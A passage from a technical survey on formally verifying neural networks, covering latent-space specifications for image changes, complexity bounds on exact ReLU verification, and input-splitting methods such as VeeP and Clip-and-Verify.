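In GenProve, the 2021 version, Mirman and colleagues kept both the proofs for whole paths and the bounds on the share of a path that satisfies the specification. Proofs for whole paths were much harder to obtain on larger classifiers. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) report in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* that GenProve proved 23.8% of whole-path queries for a network with 64,000 activations.

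### One direction for each change

A path between two photographs may change more than intended. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that a face may change gender while it turns, and that a path from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90. Constructing the path also requires a second photograph. Verifying a classifier as a dog stands up would require pictures of that dog lying and standing.

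The GCert framework starts from one image and moves its latent code in a direction that should change only one property. It finds this direction from the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. A small step Δ changes the image by about JΔ, and the squared size of that change is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ. The matrix JᵀJ therefore shows which steps change the image and which do not.

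For example, suppose a code (z₁, z₂) produces two pixels that both equal z₁ + z₂. All four entries of JᵀJ are then 2. Moving along (1, 1) changes the image as much as possible for a step of that length, while moving along (1, −1) changes nothing because the two effects cancel. For a real decoder, GCert first separates JᵀJ into a simpler matrix and a noise term, then uses a standard matrix decomposition to find perpendicular directions. On portraits of 256 × 256 pixels, it found about 35 directions that changed the image. (Yuan and colleagues used these large portraits only to demonstrate the changes, because the verifiers of the time couldn't handle them.)

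GCert also uses latent directions that leave part of an image unchanged. To open a person's eyes without altering the rest of the face, it takes a direction that changes the eye region and keeps only the component that does not change any other pixels.

GCert also retrains the generative model so that images change gradually along a segment. It picks two codes z₀ and z₁ and a point a fraction λ of the way between them, and adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

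‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀))‖

(The paper prints a minus sign before 1 − λ, but only the version given here matches the paper's description.) The penalty discourages sudden jumps, but it is zero only when the intermediate image is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two end images. For a turning head, that blend is the double exposure that a latent path was supposed to avoid. The original training loss has to counteract this by rewarding realistic images.

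Yuan and colleagues describe GCert as the first sound and complete verification for changes of this kind. If the generator is piecewise linear, a complete verifier can decide the property for every image generated from the segment. For the verification to be sound and complete for all rotations of a digit, for example, the segment would also have to generate every one of those rotations and nothing else. Yuan and colleagues argue that gradual change guarantees this, but training only encourages gradual change, and a decoder that changes gradually can still fail to produce some real images. The Jacobian also varies from code to code, so a direction that affects only rotation at the start of the segment may affect other properties further along.

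The evidence for rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing comes from samples. Yuan and colleagues generated pairs of digits, sampled codes between them and measured a rectangle drawn around each digit. If the pair differed by 30 degrees, for instance, a sample passed only if it differed from each of the two digits by at most 30 degrees. All the samples passed. This makes large overshoots unlikely, but a digit could change shape inside the rectangle without affecting the measurements.

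The paper also compares GCert with DeepG on 100 digits rotated by up to 30 degrees. The average gap between a pixel's lowest and highest values was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. GCert's gap is about 40% smaller than DeepG's, and DeepG's is 60% larger than GCert's, which may be why the paper gives both percentages. But DeepG's bounds contain every image that the rotation formula produces, while GCert's contain every image that the decoder produces, so part of the difference could come from rotated digits that the decoder misses.

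With a complete verifier, GCert took between one and four seconds to find how far an input could be altered before a classifier's answer changed. A small, fully connected network tolerated rotations of up to 41.1 degrees. A six-layer convolutional network tolerated up to 72.3 degrees, and training the same architecture on augmented data raised this to 90.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

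The decoder adds a lot of computation to verification because the verifier has to process all the decoder's neurons before it reaches the classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid this by building the encoder on top of the classifier's early layers, which turn an image into a list of features. The remaining layers, called the task head, turn the features into a label. An added function h converts the features into a latent code. Because h is invertible, each code corresponds to exactly one list of features.

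For a set Z of codes, the matching features are h⁻¹(Z), and the verifier only has to check the task head on that set. The decoder is still needed to train the latent space and display counterexamples, but the proof does not use it.

This also changes what the proof covers. If the code of a real photograph lies in Z, its features lie in h⁻¹(Z), so the proof applies to the photograph itself, even if the decoder can't generate it. When the decoder is in front of the classifier, the proof doesn't even cover the original photograph, because the path starts from the decoder's imperfect reconstruction of it.

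Hanspal and Lomuscio compared the two approaches on 100 head turns, using a classifier that predicts gender from a face. The table shows three decoders of increasing size and two versions of the new method that keep different amounts of the classifier in the task head. The FID score measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so a lower score means better image quality.

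| Method | Activations to verify | Proved / refuted / undecided | Mean time per proof | FID score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 / 39 / 0 | 6.8 s | 219 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 / 29 / 7 | 22.3 s | 107 |
| ResNet18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 / 42 / 58 | – | 90 |
| Invertible h, 32-number codes | 64 | 99 / 1 / 0 | 0.4 s | 114 |
| Invertible h, 392-number codes | 1,300 | 91 / 9 / 0 | 2.7 s | 102 |

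The decoder with the best images led to no proofs, and more than half of its queries timed out. The new method was much faster at similar image quality. It also produced more proofs, but this doesn't show that the classifier is safer than it appears from the other rows, because each row uses a different latent space and therefore a different set of inputs.

A counterexample from the new method is a latent code, and the image decoded from it may not fool the classifier. On faces, only 34% of the counterexamples decoded to images that fooled it. A short search from each code found a working counterexample nearby in every case. On traffic signs, the search raised the success rate from 85% to 92%.

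### Boxes of codes

Hanspal and Lomuscio also verified sets other than segments. In one kind, only a single coordinate of the code varies, and they trained that coordinate to control one property, such as the angle of a traffic sign. For many images, the classifier's answer was provably stable over nearly the whole range of that coordinate. Varying a coordinate without this training could change the object itself, and the provable ranges were much shorter.

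The other kind is a box that lets every coordinate vary by up to ε, which should contain many different variations of an image. The results for these boxes were poor. With 32-number codes, the largest ε at which any query could be proved was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of queries succeeded at that size.

A line segment has no thickness, so the code of a new photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. A proof for a segment therefore covers hardly any real photographs besides the two at its ends. A box can contain the codes of new photographs, but the boxes that Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify were tiny.

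### Camera views and weather

For a controller that steers from a camera, the generator needs inputs with a physical meaning. If the controller steers an aircraft along a runway, the generator could take the aircraft's sideways offset and heading, plus a few latent numbers for everything else that affects the picture, such as shadows and tyre marks. The generator and controller together form a network that maps the aircraft's state to a steering command, with no camera image as input.

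The verifier can then divide the possible states into small cells and, for each cell, bound the steering command over all its states and all values of the latent numbers. A model of the aircraft's motion turns this range of commands into a set of possible next states. If no sequence of cells leads off the runway, the controller is safe for every view the generator can produce. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite 2022 work by Katz, Corso and colleagues, which applied generative models to controllers that use images, as one of only two earlier efforts to verify networks on sets of latent codes.

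This approach requires more computation because each latent number adds a dimension to the input set. Leaving the latent numbers out would mean assuming that each position has only one possible view.

Weather affects the whole picture. GCert handles it with a model trained on two collections of photographs, for example one from sunny days and one from rainy days. The collections don't have to show the same places. One network learns to make sunny scenes rainy and another learns the reverse, and applying both in turn should return the original picture. An extra input controls the strength of the effect, so the input set for a given photograph is a path with one parameter. Yuan and colleagues used this kind of model on dashboard-camera images, for networks that predict steering angles.

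A learned change can also have several parameters. A conditional variational autoencoder receives the original image along with the code, so the code only has to describe the change. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite Wong and Kolter's result that, after sufficient training, a ball of codes in such a model contains enough variations of the image to be useful for checking robustness, though not necessarily every variation that could occur.

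### Generated images and real ones

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover the images the model has learned to generate, which may differ from what a camera would record. The wildfire detector's learned blur network had a similar gap, but the engineers could compare that network with the manufacturer's function. No such function exists for a turning head, so nobody can compute the correct image for a given code.

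Errors in the generator can make a classifier look more robust than it is. If a decoder can't draw glasses, a path meant to add them produces nearly identical images, and the verifier easily proves that the label stays the same. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCert cannot certify a change missing from the generator's training data, and they suggest training the generator further on examples of that change.

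One response is to measure how well the generated set covers real images. Katz and colleagues evaluated their generator by distances between images, while Hanspal and Lomuscio measured distances between codes. They produced images of an object at several intermediate angles, encoded them, and checked how far the codes lay from the segment between the codes for the two extreme angles. Most were much closer than in an untrained latent space, and additional training that encouraged the encoder and decoder to invert each other brought them closer still. These tests can expose a poor generator, but they can't show that a generator covers every case.

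Another response is to add a ball around each generated image, which turns the path into a tube. The radius has to be large enough to reach the real images. For a photograph x with code e(x), the distance to the nearest image on the path is at most

‖x − G(e(x))‖ + K·d

where d is the distance from e(x) to the segment of codes and K is a Lipschitz constant for the decoder. The first term is the decoder's reconstruction error, and the second limits how much the image can change between e(x) and the nearest code on the segment. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, present a method for computing a guaranteed K, which gives tight bounds on small networks and can also handle some common types of image generator.

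For the moving dot, suppose the reconstruction error is at most 0.04 in each pixel, K is 2 and d is at most 0.03. Every pixel of the photograph is then within 0.04 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.1 of the matching pixel in some generated image on the path. The detector's value min(p₁, p₃) is 0 along the path, so it is at most 0.1 for the photograph. If the detector reports two dots only when this value exceeds 0.2, it gives the right answer for the photograph.

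If a photograph already exists, running the detector on it is simpler than using the bound. The bound is useful for photographs that nobody has taken yet, but then the error and the distance must be estimated from other photographs, which may not be representative. Like a tube around a curve, the ball also adds one parameter per pixel value, or 12,288 for a 64 × 64 colour image.

A better generator would shrink the gap, but it also makes the proof harder, as the results for the ResNet18 decoder show. Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, are likely to be even harder to verify because they create an image by running a large denoising network many times. A verifier would have to process all those runs in sequence, followed by the classifier.

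Mirman and colleagues note that someone who trusts either the generator or the attribute detector can use the proof to check the other. Someone who trusts neither can still read it as a proof that the two networks are consistent with each other. This narrower claim needs no assumption about real images. If the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because the networks may share the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on the same photographs, as they were in the CelebA experiments.

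## How worst-case cost grows with the dimension of the input set

Hanspal and Lomuscio could prove properties along segments of latent codes, but very few for boxes in which every coordinate varied. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not extend their exact analysis beyond two dimensions. Better software would help in both cases, but part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. The number of linear regions that an input set can meet grows very quickly with the set's dimension, and most complexity theorists would expect this growth to slow every exact verifier in the worst case.

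### Pieces cut by one layer

Let k be the dimension of a flat input set, n the number of neurons in each layer and l the number of ReLU layers. A first-layer neuron switches where an affine function of the input is zero. This happens at a point if the input set is a line, along a line if it is a plane, and along a plane if it is three-dimensional.

On a line, n switching points make at most n + 1 pieces. On a plane, the first switching line makes two pieces. The second crosses the first at most once, so it has at most two stretches, each of which cuts one existing piece in two. The nth line crosses each earlier line at most once, so it has at most n stretches and adds at most n pieces. Together, n lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) pieces, or 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

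The same argument works in every dimension. A new switching surface adds one piece for each part into which the earlier surfaces divide it, and that is the same counting problem one dimension lower. The result is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, point out that for a fixed dimension this grows only like nᵏ/k!. But if k is at least n, the sum is 2ⁿ, one piece for every on/off pattern. A norm ball around a 3,072-value image can therefore meet up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions of a single layer with 1,000 neurons.

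### Pieces multiply from layer to layer

The layers so far compute an affine function on each piece, so the next layer can cut each piece into as many parts as the first layer cut the whole set. The bound for l layers is therefore the one-layer bound raised to the power l, which grows like n^(lk) for fixed k and l. On a line, the bound is (n + 1)^l, consistent with the O(n^l) bound that Sotoudeh and Thakur prove for ExactLine.

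| Dimension k | Pieces after one layer of 1,000 neurons | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 |
| 2 | 500,501 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 166,667,501 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 7.1 × 10⁴⁶ |

These are upper limits, and a neuron that never switches on the input set cuts nothing. Some networks do come close to the limit, however. The two-neuron layer

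2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and ten copies give a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces from only 20 neurons. With n neurons per layer, the same trick produces n^l pieces on a line, so no better general bound could have a smaller exponent.

### Curves and curved patches

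On a polynomial curve of degree p, each neuron can switch up to p times per piece. A layer of n neurons therefore cuts each piece into at most pn + 1 parts, and l layers produce at most (pn + 1)^l pieces. For a parabola and two layers of 1,000 neurons, the bound is 2,001², or about 4 million pieces, compared with about 1 million for a straight segment. Curvature multiplies the bound by roughly p^l but does not change the exponent of n.

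When a photograph is rotated by θ, its path between kinks involves sines and cosines of θ and 2θ, so a neuron can switch at most four times on each piece. With K stretches between kinks, the bound is K(4n + 1)^l. The number of pixels affects this bound through the factor K, not the exponent.

The number of pieces grows similarly for curved patches with more parameters. A theorem of Warren limits the number of sign patterns of n polynomials of degree p in k variables to (4epn/k)ᵏ when n is at least k, where e ≈ 2.718. Applying it layer by layer again gives a count that grows like n^(lk) for fixed p, k and l. Each piece is harder to check, though, because its sides are curved and linear programming no longer applies.

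### Polynomial time for fixed depth and dimension

If a program can list the pieces efficiently, a bound on their number also gives a bound on running time. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe such a program for flat input sets. It stores each piece as a list of linear inequalities together with the affine formula that holds there. At each new layer, it lists the parts into which that layer's neurons can divide each piece, discards those with no interior, and updates the formula for the rest. After the last layer, it solves one linear program for each output constraint on each piece to find the worst output there.

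The total time is at most n^(lk) times a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. So if the depth and the dimension of the input set are fixed, exact verification takes time polynomial in the network's width. This also holds in three or more dimensions because, in exact arithmetic, using lists of inequalities avoids the bookkeeping that limited SyReNN to two dimensions.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take very long to run. With five ReLU layers and a three-dimensional input set, the exponent is 15, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

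Ferlez and Shoukry prove polynomial bounds for two specific architectures. For a network with one hidden layer, the number of linear programs grows at most like nᵏ⁺². The other architecture, the two-level lattice network, computes N affine functions of the input, takes the minimum over each of M chosen groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. For example, the tent-shaped layer above equals min(2t, 2 − 2t) for t between 0 and 1, so it uses two affine functions and one group.

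Each pair of the N functions is equal on at most one flat surface, so there are at most N(N − 1)/2 such surfaces. Within each region between the surfaces, the order of the N values is fixed, so each minimum and maximum selects the same function throughout and the network is affine. The number of pieces therefore grows at most like N²ᵏ, however many ReLU layers compute the minima and maxima. The full running-time bound is also polynomial in N and M for a fixed input dimension.

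This doesn't make deep networks easy to verify, because converting one into lattice form can make it much larger. Each of the zigzag's 1,024 pieces has its own affine formula, so a lattice network needs at least 1,024 affine functions to represent what the deep network computes with 20 neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge that their bounds show how verification time depends on a network's size, but not how large a network must be to express a given function.

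### Can the dimension leave the exponent?

An algorithm that takes nᵏ steps is polynomial for each fixed dimension k, but every extra dimension multiplies the number of steps by n. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has a better kind of algorithm, one that takes h(k)·Nᶜ steps, where N is the size of the problem's description, c is a constant and h can be any function. The dimension would then affect only the factor h(k), which doesn't depend on the network.

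In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) studied the closely related problem of deciding whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. This happens when the neurons that are on in some region have weight vectors that don't span the input space. For a layer with n neurons and k input dimensions, checking every region takes about nᵏ operations. Their algorithm instead searches for such a region by switching on one neuron at a time. By Helly's theorem, it has to try at most k + 1 neurons at each step, and it needs at most k steps because each adds a new direction to the span. It therefore tries at most (k + 1)ᵏ combinations, however many neurons the layer has. For k = 10, that is about 26 billion.

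Whether verification had a similar shortcut was still an open problem in 2025. Froese and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that it does not, under standard assumptions. They consider a basic form of the question, which is whether a network with k inputs and one output ever produces a positive output. A complete verifier must be able to answer this, because a positive output is a counterexample to the property "the output never exceeds zero".

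They prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to k, even for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would therefore give one for many other problems for which none is known. The best known of these is the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to each other.

The theorem also shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves the problem in h(k)·N^(o(k)) steps, where o(k) means an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of clauses with three literals each, requires at least exponential time in the number of variables.

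### A clique hidden in a network

To prove the theorem, Froese and colleagues turn a graph into a network. They start from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour.

Suppose there are three colours and six nodes. Number the red nodes 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The edges join 2 to 4, 4 to 13, 2 to 13 and 1 to 8, so the nodes 2, 4 and 13 form a clique. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

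- For each colour, a function of that colour's input with a narrow spike of height 1 at each node's number. It is zero elsewhere.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of the two inputs with a spike of height 1 at the sum for each edge. For red and green, the spikes are at 6 and 9.

Each spike takes three ReLUs, so the network has one hidden layer of 30 neurons. At the input (2, 4, 13), all six terms equal 1 and the output is 6. At (1, 8, 13), the three node terms equal 1, but only one pair, 1 and 8, is an edge, so the output is 4.

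The node numbers must give each pair a different sum. If the red nodes were 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would produce a spike at 5, and the network would also treat 2 and 3 as connected.

Inputs between the node numbers can't raise the output above 5 unless the clique exists. An output above 5 requires all six terms to be positive, so every input must be close to a node number and every sum must be close to the sum for an edge, which means the selected nodes form a clique. Subtracting 5 from the output therefore gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when the clique exists.

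The number of inputs is the size of the clique, so a fast algorithm for low-dimensional verification would also find small cliques quickly. Older hardness proofs didn't establish this because their input dimension grew with the size of the problem. (A further step removes the biases at the cost of one extra input.)

### What the theorem implies for low-dimensional sets

The construction works if the inputs range over a sufficiently large box, so the theorem applies to the boxes of parameters that image transformations use. The construction also rules out fast approximation, because the maximum of the shifted network is either 1 or at most 0, and an algorithm that could estimate it to within any fixed factor, however large, could distinguish the two cases. A verifier based on relaxation can still run quickly in high dimensions, but no fast method can guarantee bounds within a fixed factor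 of the true maximum.

The same limit applies to methods that depend on a Lipschitz constant, such as replacing a curve with chords. Froese and colleagues prove that estimating the constant to within any factor is also W[1]-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

For one hidden layer without biases, there is an equivalent problem in geometry. A zonotope is the set of points obtained by adding up one point from each of several segments that start at the origin. The neurons with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights define another, and the output is never positive exactly when the first lies inside the second. For

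max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

the first zonotope is the unit square and the second is its diagonal. The square doesn't fit inside the diagonal, so the output must be positive somewhere, and at (1, −1) it is 1. Checking whether one zonotope contains another is a common task in robotics and control, and the theorem shows that it is hard in the same sense.

Froese and colleagues describe enumeration as essentially optimal in terms of how the exponent grows, but constant factors in the exponent remain open. An algorithm that took N^(k/10) steps instead of Nᵏ would not contradict the theorem, but in ten dimensions it would take N steps instead of N¹⁰.

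### Depth makes even a line hard

Verification can be hard even for low-dimensional input sets if the network's depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with a one-dimensional input ever outputs a positive value is NP-hard when the number of layers can grow. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must also grow with the number of layers.

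The proof encodes several choices as the digits of one number. The first ReLU layer has a step at each of 100, 200, …, 900, and an input of 472 passes the first four, which gives the digit 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next layer extracts the 7 in the same way. After a few layers the network has recovered all three choices, and its remaining layers can use them to evaluate a logical formula. This turns a search over many dimensions into a search along a line. ExactLine is efficient on a line only because practical networks have a modest number of layers and far fewer linear pieces than the worst case.

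### Hardness over balls

When the input dimension can grow, one hidden layer and one output are enough to make verification coNP-hard. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, called certificates, that a computer can check quickly. Verification belongs to coNP because a counterexample proves a "no". In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Wurm describes the usual certificate, an activation pattern and a violated constraint. Solving a linear program then confirms that some input produces both.

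The 2024 result from Froese and colleagues holds for every input set that contains an open set, such as a ball of any radius, so shrinking the ball doesn't make the worst case easier. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding biases can shift the network so that the same holds around the centre of any ball.

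This result applies only to input sets that contain an open set, so it doesn't cover a segment or a curve in pixel space. A k-dimensional patch does contain an open set when it is written in terms of its own k parameters, but the verification problem is then coNP-hard only if k can grow.

### Random noise on the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not, in general, disappear when the weights change slightly. In its model, an adversary chooses a network, Gaussian noise changes every weight and bias, and the verifier has to handle the resulting network. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, its numerical precision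 and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network. The theorem holds for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) and for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1.

The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses in a network with four ReLUs per clause. Over the unit box, the network's maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. Distinguishing a satisfiable formula from one in which at least a tenth of the clauses fail under every assignment is NP-hard. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. On average, the noise can move the output by at most about 0.009m, which is less than this margin. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.0003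 for 64 clauses.

The network has one input for each variable in the formula, so the theorem doesn't cover input sets of fixed low dimension, for which enumeration already handles networks with a single hidden layer in polynomial time. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the clique networks stay hard under noise. Their two cases differ by only 1 however large the graph is, and noise on thousands of weights could add up to more than that. Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks.

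Weights that remain uncertain during verification are a different case from weights that noise changes once beforehand. Wurm proves that if each weight can take any value in a small range, finding a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, because an uncertain weight multiplies values that depend on other uncertain weights.

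### Random and trained networks

Average-case theory gives much lower counts. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick considered networks with random weights and biases. They proved that the expected number of regions per unit of volume, in a large enough k-dimensional cube, is at most

(T·M)ᵏ / k!

where M is now the total number of neurons in the network. The constant T depends on how large the network's gradients are and how tightly the biases cluster around particular values.

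The exponent in the average-case bound depends on the dimension of the input set but not on the number of layers. For a network with five layers of 1,000 neurons and a two-dimensional input set, the worst-case bound is about 3 × 10²⁸ pieces, while the average-case bound is 12.5 million per unit of area if T is 1. For the same network and T, the average-case bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰ per unit of volume in three dimensions and 3 × 10³⁰ in ten.

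This is compatible with the noise result. Soltanalian's input dimension grows with the formula, so k grows too. Weak noise also leaves the biases tightly clustered, which makes T large.

The theorem describes an average over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for a particular trained network, whose weights are fixed. Training usually starts from random weights, so one could treat it as a random process too, but the theorem would then need limits on the gradients and on the clustering of biases after training, and nobody can assume these in advance. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that region counts stay near the average-case prediction during training, even when a network has to memorise its data. The piece counts that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured on trained image classifiers are also far below the worst case.

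## What verification costs in practice and how splitting controls it

Real queries are usually much easier than the worst case. When there are only a few parameters, the computation they require depends heavily on how the verifier divides the parameter range into parts (input splitting).

Splitting the range of each of k parameters into s parts gives sᵏ subproblems. The table uses s = 100 and assumes each subproblem takes a tenth of a second.

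| Parameters | Parts | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 28 hours |

A fourth parameter would raise the total to almost four months. Graphics processors can shorten all of these times by handling many parts at once, but each extra parameter still multiplies the work by 100.

The extra runs make the relaxation much tighter. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each of which switches at one angle, and these angles are spread evenly over a range of 100 degrees. Without splitting, the verifier relaxes all 1,000 neurons in one run. If it splits the range into 100 one-degree parts, it needs 100 runs but relaxes only about 10 neurons in each. If each neuron's input changes at a steady rate, the gap between the ReLU and the line above it is also 100 times smaller. The layer's total relaxation error in each run therefore falls by a factor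 of about 10,000.

### Splitting parameters or neurons

Splitting on neurons can work better when there are many parameters. Take a network with the output

y = 0.1 + a − b

where neurons a and b both compute max(0, s), and s is a sum of k parameters that ranges from −1 to 1. The two neurons cancel, so y is always 0.1. Linear bounds relax each neuron separately and give only y ≥ −0.4.

Splitting on the neurons gives two cases, s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0. Both neurons are on in the first case and off in the second, so solving two subproblems proves that y is positive for any k. With input splitting, s has to vary by less than 0.4 within each part. If the parameters have equal ranges, an even grid needs six parts per parameter, which makes about 60 million parts for ten parameters. A verifier that splits only where necessary could skip the parts where s stays clearly positive or negative, but many would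 remain.

Input splitting works better than neuron splitting when there are few parameters and many neurons that switch. If 3,000 neurons switch at angles spread evenly over the range of a rotation, halving the range leaves about 1,500 in each half, whereas splitting on one neuron may fix little more than that neuron's own state. Splitting the range also tightens the bounds on sines, products and other operations in the transformation layers.

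Current tools split inputs, neurons or both. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes PyRAT as splitting inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once.

### Choosing the size of the parts

Mohapatra and colleagues found that plain splitting could need about 40,000 parts, which would take 11 hours at one second per part. Their refinement for Semantify-NN divides the range into coarse parts, then divides each coarse part more finely to compute tighter bounds on the transformation layers. It combines these bounds and passes them through the rest of the network, so the verifier runs only once per coarse part. The fine division adds little time because the classifier usually accounts for most of the computation. Singh and colleagues' rotation proof also used two levels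 of division, with only 220 runs of DeepPoly for 66,000 small intervals.

Splitting the range into equal parts wastes time when some of the range is easier to verify than the rest. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1, and the verifier can prove parts up to ¼ wide in the first three quarters but only up to 1/32 wide in the last quarter. Equal parts must then be 1/32 wide, which takes 32 runs. Branch and bound starts with the whole range and halves every part that fails. It takes 21 runs, 10 of which fail. If the right widths were known in advance, 11 runs would be enough.

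VeeP, the method that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) present in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, tries to predict these widths. It starts at the original image and works outwards, using the results so far to estimate two functions of the next part's width δ. The "sensitivity" predicts whether the verifier will succeed. The "proof velocity" is the width proved per unit of time, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found to follow roughly

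V(δ) = αδe^(−βδ)

because wide parts trigger additional refinement and the running time then grows about exponentially. This function peaks at δ = 1/β. If β is 2, the most efficient width is ½. A part of width 1 covers twice as much but takes about 2.7 times as long. VeeP chooses the width with the highest velocity among those it expects to succeed. A bad prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof, since the verifier still checks every part.

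Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. The networks ranged from fully connected digit classifiers to ResNets for CIFAR-10 and AlexNet for ImageNet. They verified each part with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The table shows average results with a 90-minute time limit.

| Method | Share of the largest provable range | Time |
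|---|---|---|
| VeeP | 96% | 29 minutes |
| Branch and bound | 74% | 54 minutes |
| Equal parts | 73% | 62 minutes |

Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as equal splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as an idealised method that is given the best width for every step.

VeeP stops when the verifier fails on a part of the smallest allowed width, and treats that part as containing a counterexample. Its proof for the range up to that part is sound, but the network may also be safe beyond it.

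### Discarding what is already proved

A failed run can still prove the property for some of the inputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to shrink the remaining subproblems.

Suppose two parameters each range from 0 to 1, and the verifier finds that the output is at least 4θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1. This bound is −1 at (0, 0), so it doesn't prove that the output is positive on the whole square. But the bound is positive everywhere outside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (¼, 0) and (0, ½), so the verifier only needs to check that triangle further.

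Relaxed clipping replaces the square with the smallest box around the triangle, which is ¼ wide and ½ high. This removes seven eighths of the area, and a short formula gives the new limits. Complete clipping uses the triangle itself to compute bounds on neurons inside the network. If a neuron's input is θ₁ + θ₂ − 0.6, the upper limit of that input is 1.4 on the square, 0.15 on the smaller box and −0.1 on the triangle. Complete clipping therefore shows that the neuron is off, so the verifier doesn't have to relax it.

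Each of these neuron bounds is the solution to a linear program. With one added constraint, the linear program reduces to a search over a single number, which can be done by sorting a list. With several constraints, Zhou and colleagues repeat this search on a graphics processor for each constraint in turn. Each round took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

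Clipping was added to α,β-CROWN and tested on three competition benchmarks that suit input splitting: one on the stability of neural controllers, ACAS Xu, and NN4Sys, which contains networks for databases and video streaming. The relaxed version in the table clips each half separately after a split.

| Method | Stability: subproblems / time | ACAS Xu: subproblems / time | NN4Sys: subproblems / time |
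|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million / 115 s | 7.2 million / 281 s | 4.4 million / 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 66.4 million / 98 s | 2.6 million / 150 s | 2.3 million / 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million / 84 s | 1.5 million / 169 s | 2.1 million / 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on NN4Sys the extra work per subproblem made it the slowest method. The unclipped results appear to come from the 2024 competition, so different hardware may explain some of the time differences. Clipping produced only one additional proof across the three benchmarks.

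Clipping mattered more for a harder task, proving the stability of a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six coordinates. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. An even grid of 1.1 billion cells would divide each coordinate into only about 32 parts, so verification is already very demanding in six dimensions.

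Clipping also works with neuron splitting. On a benchmark of norm balls around CIFAR-100 photographs, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126, out of at most 168. None of the input-splitting tests involved image transformations, so it's unclear how much clipping would help with a rotation.

### Giving the problem to a current tool

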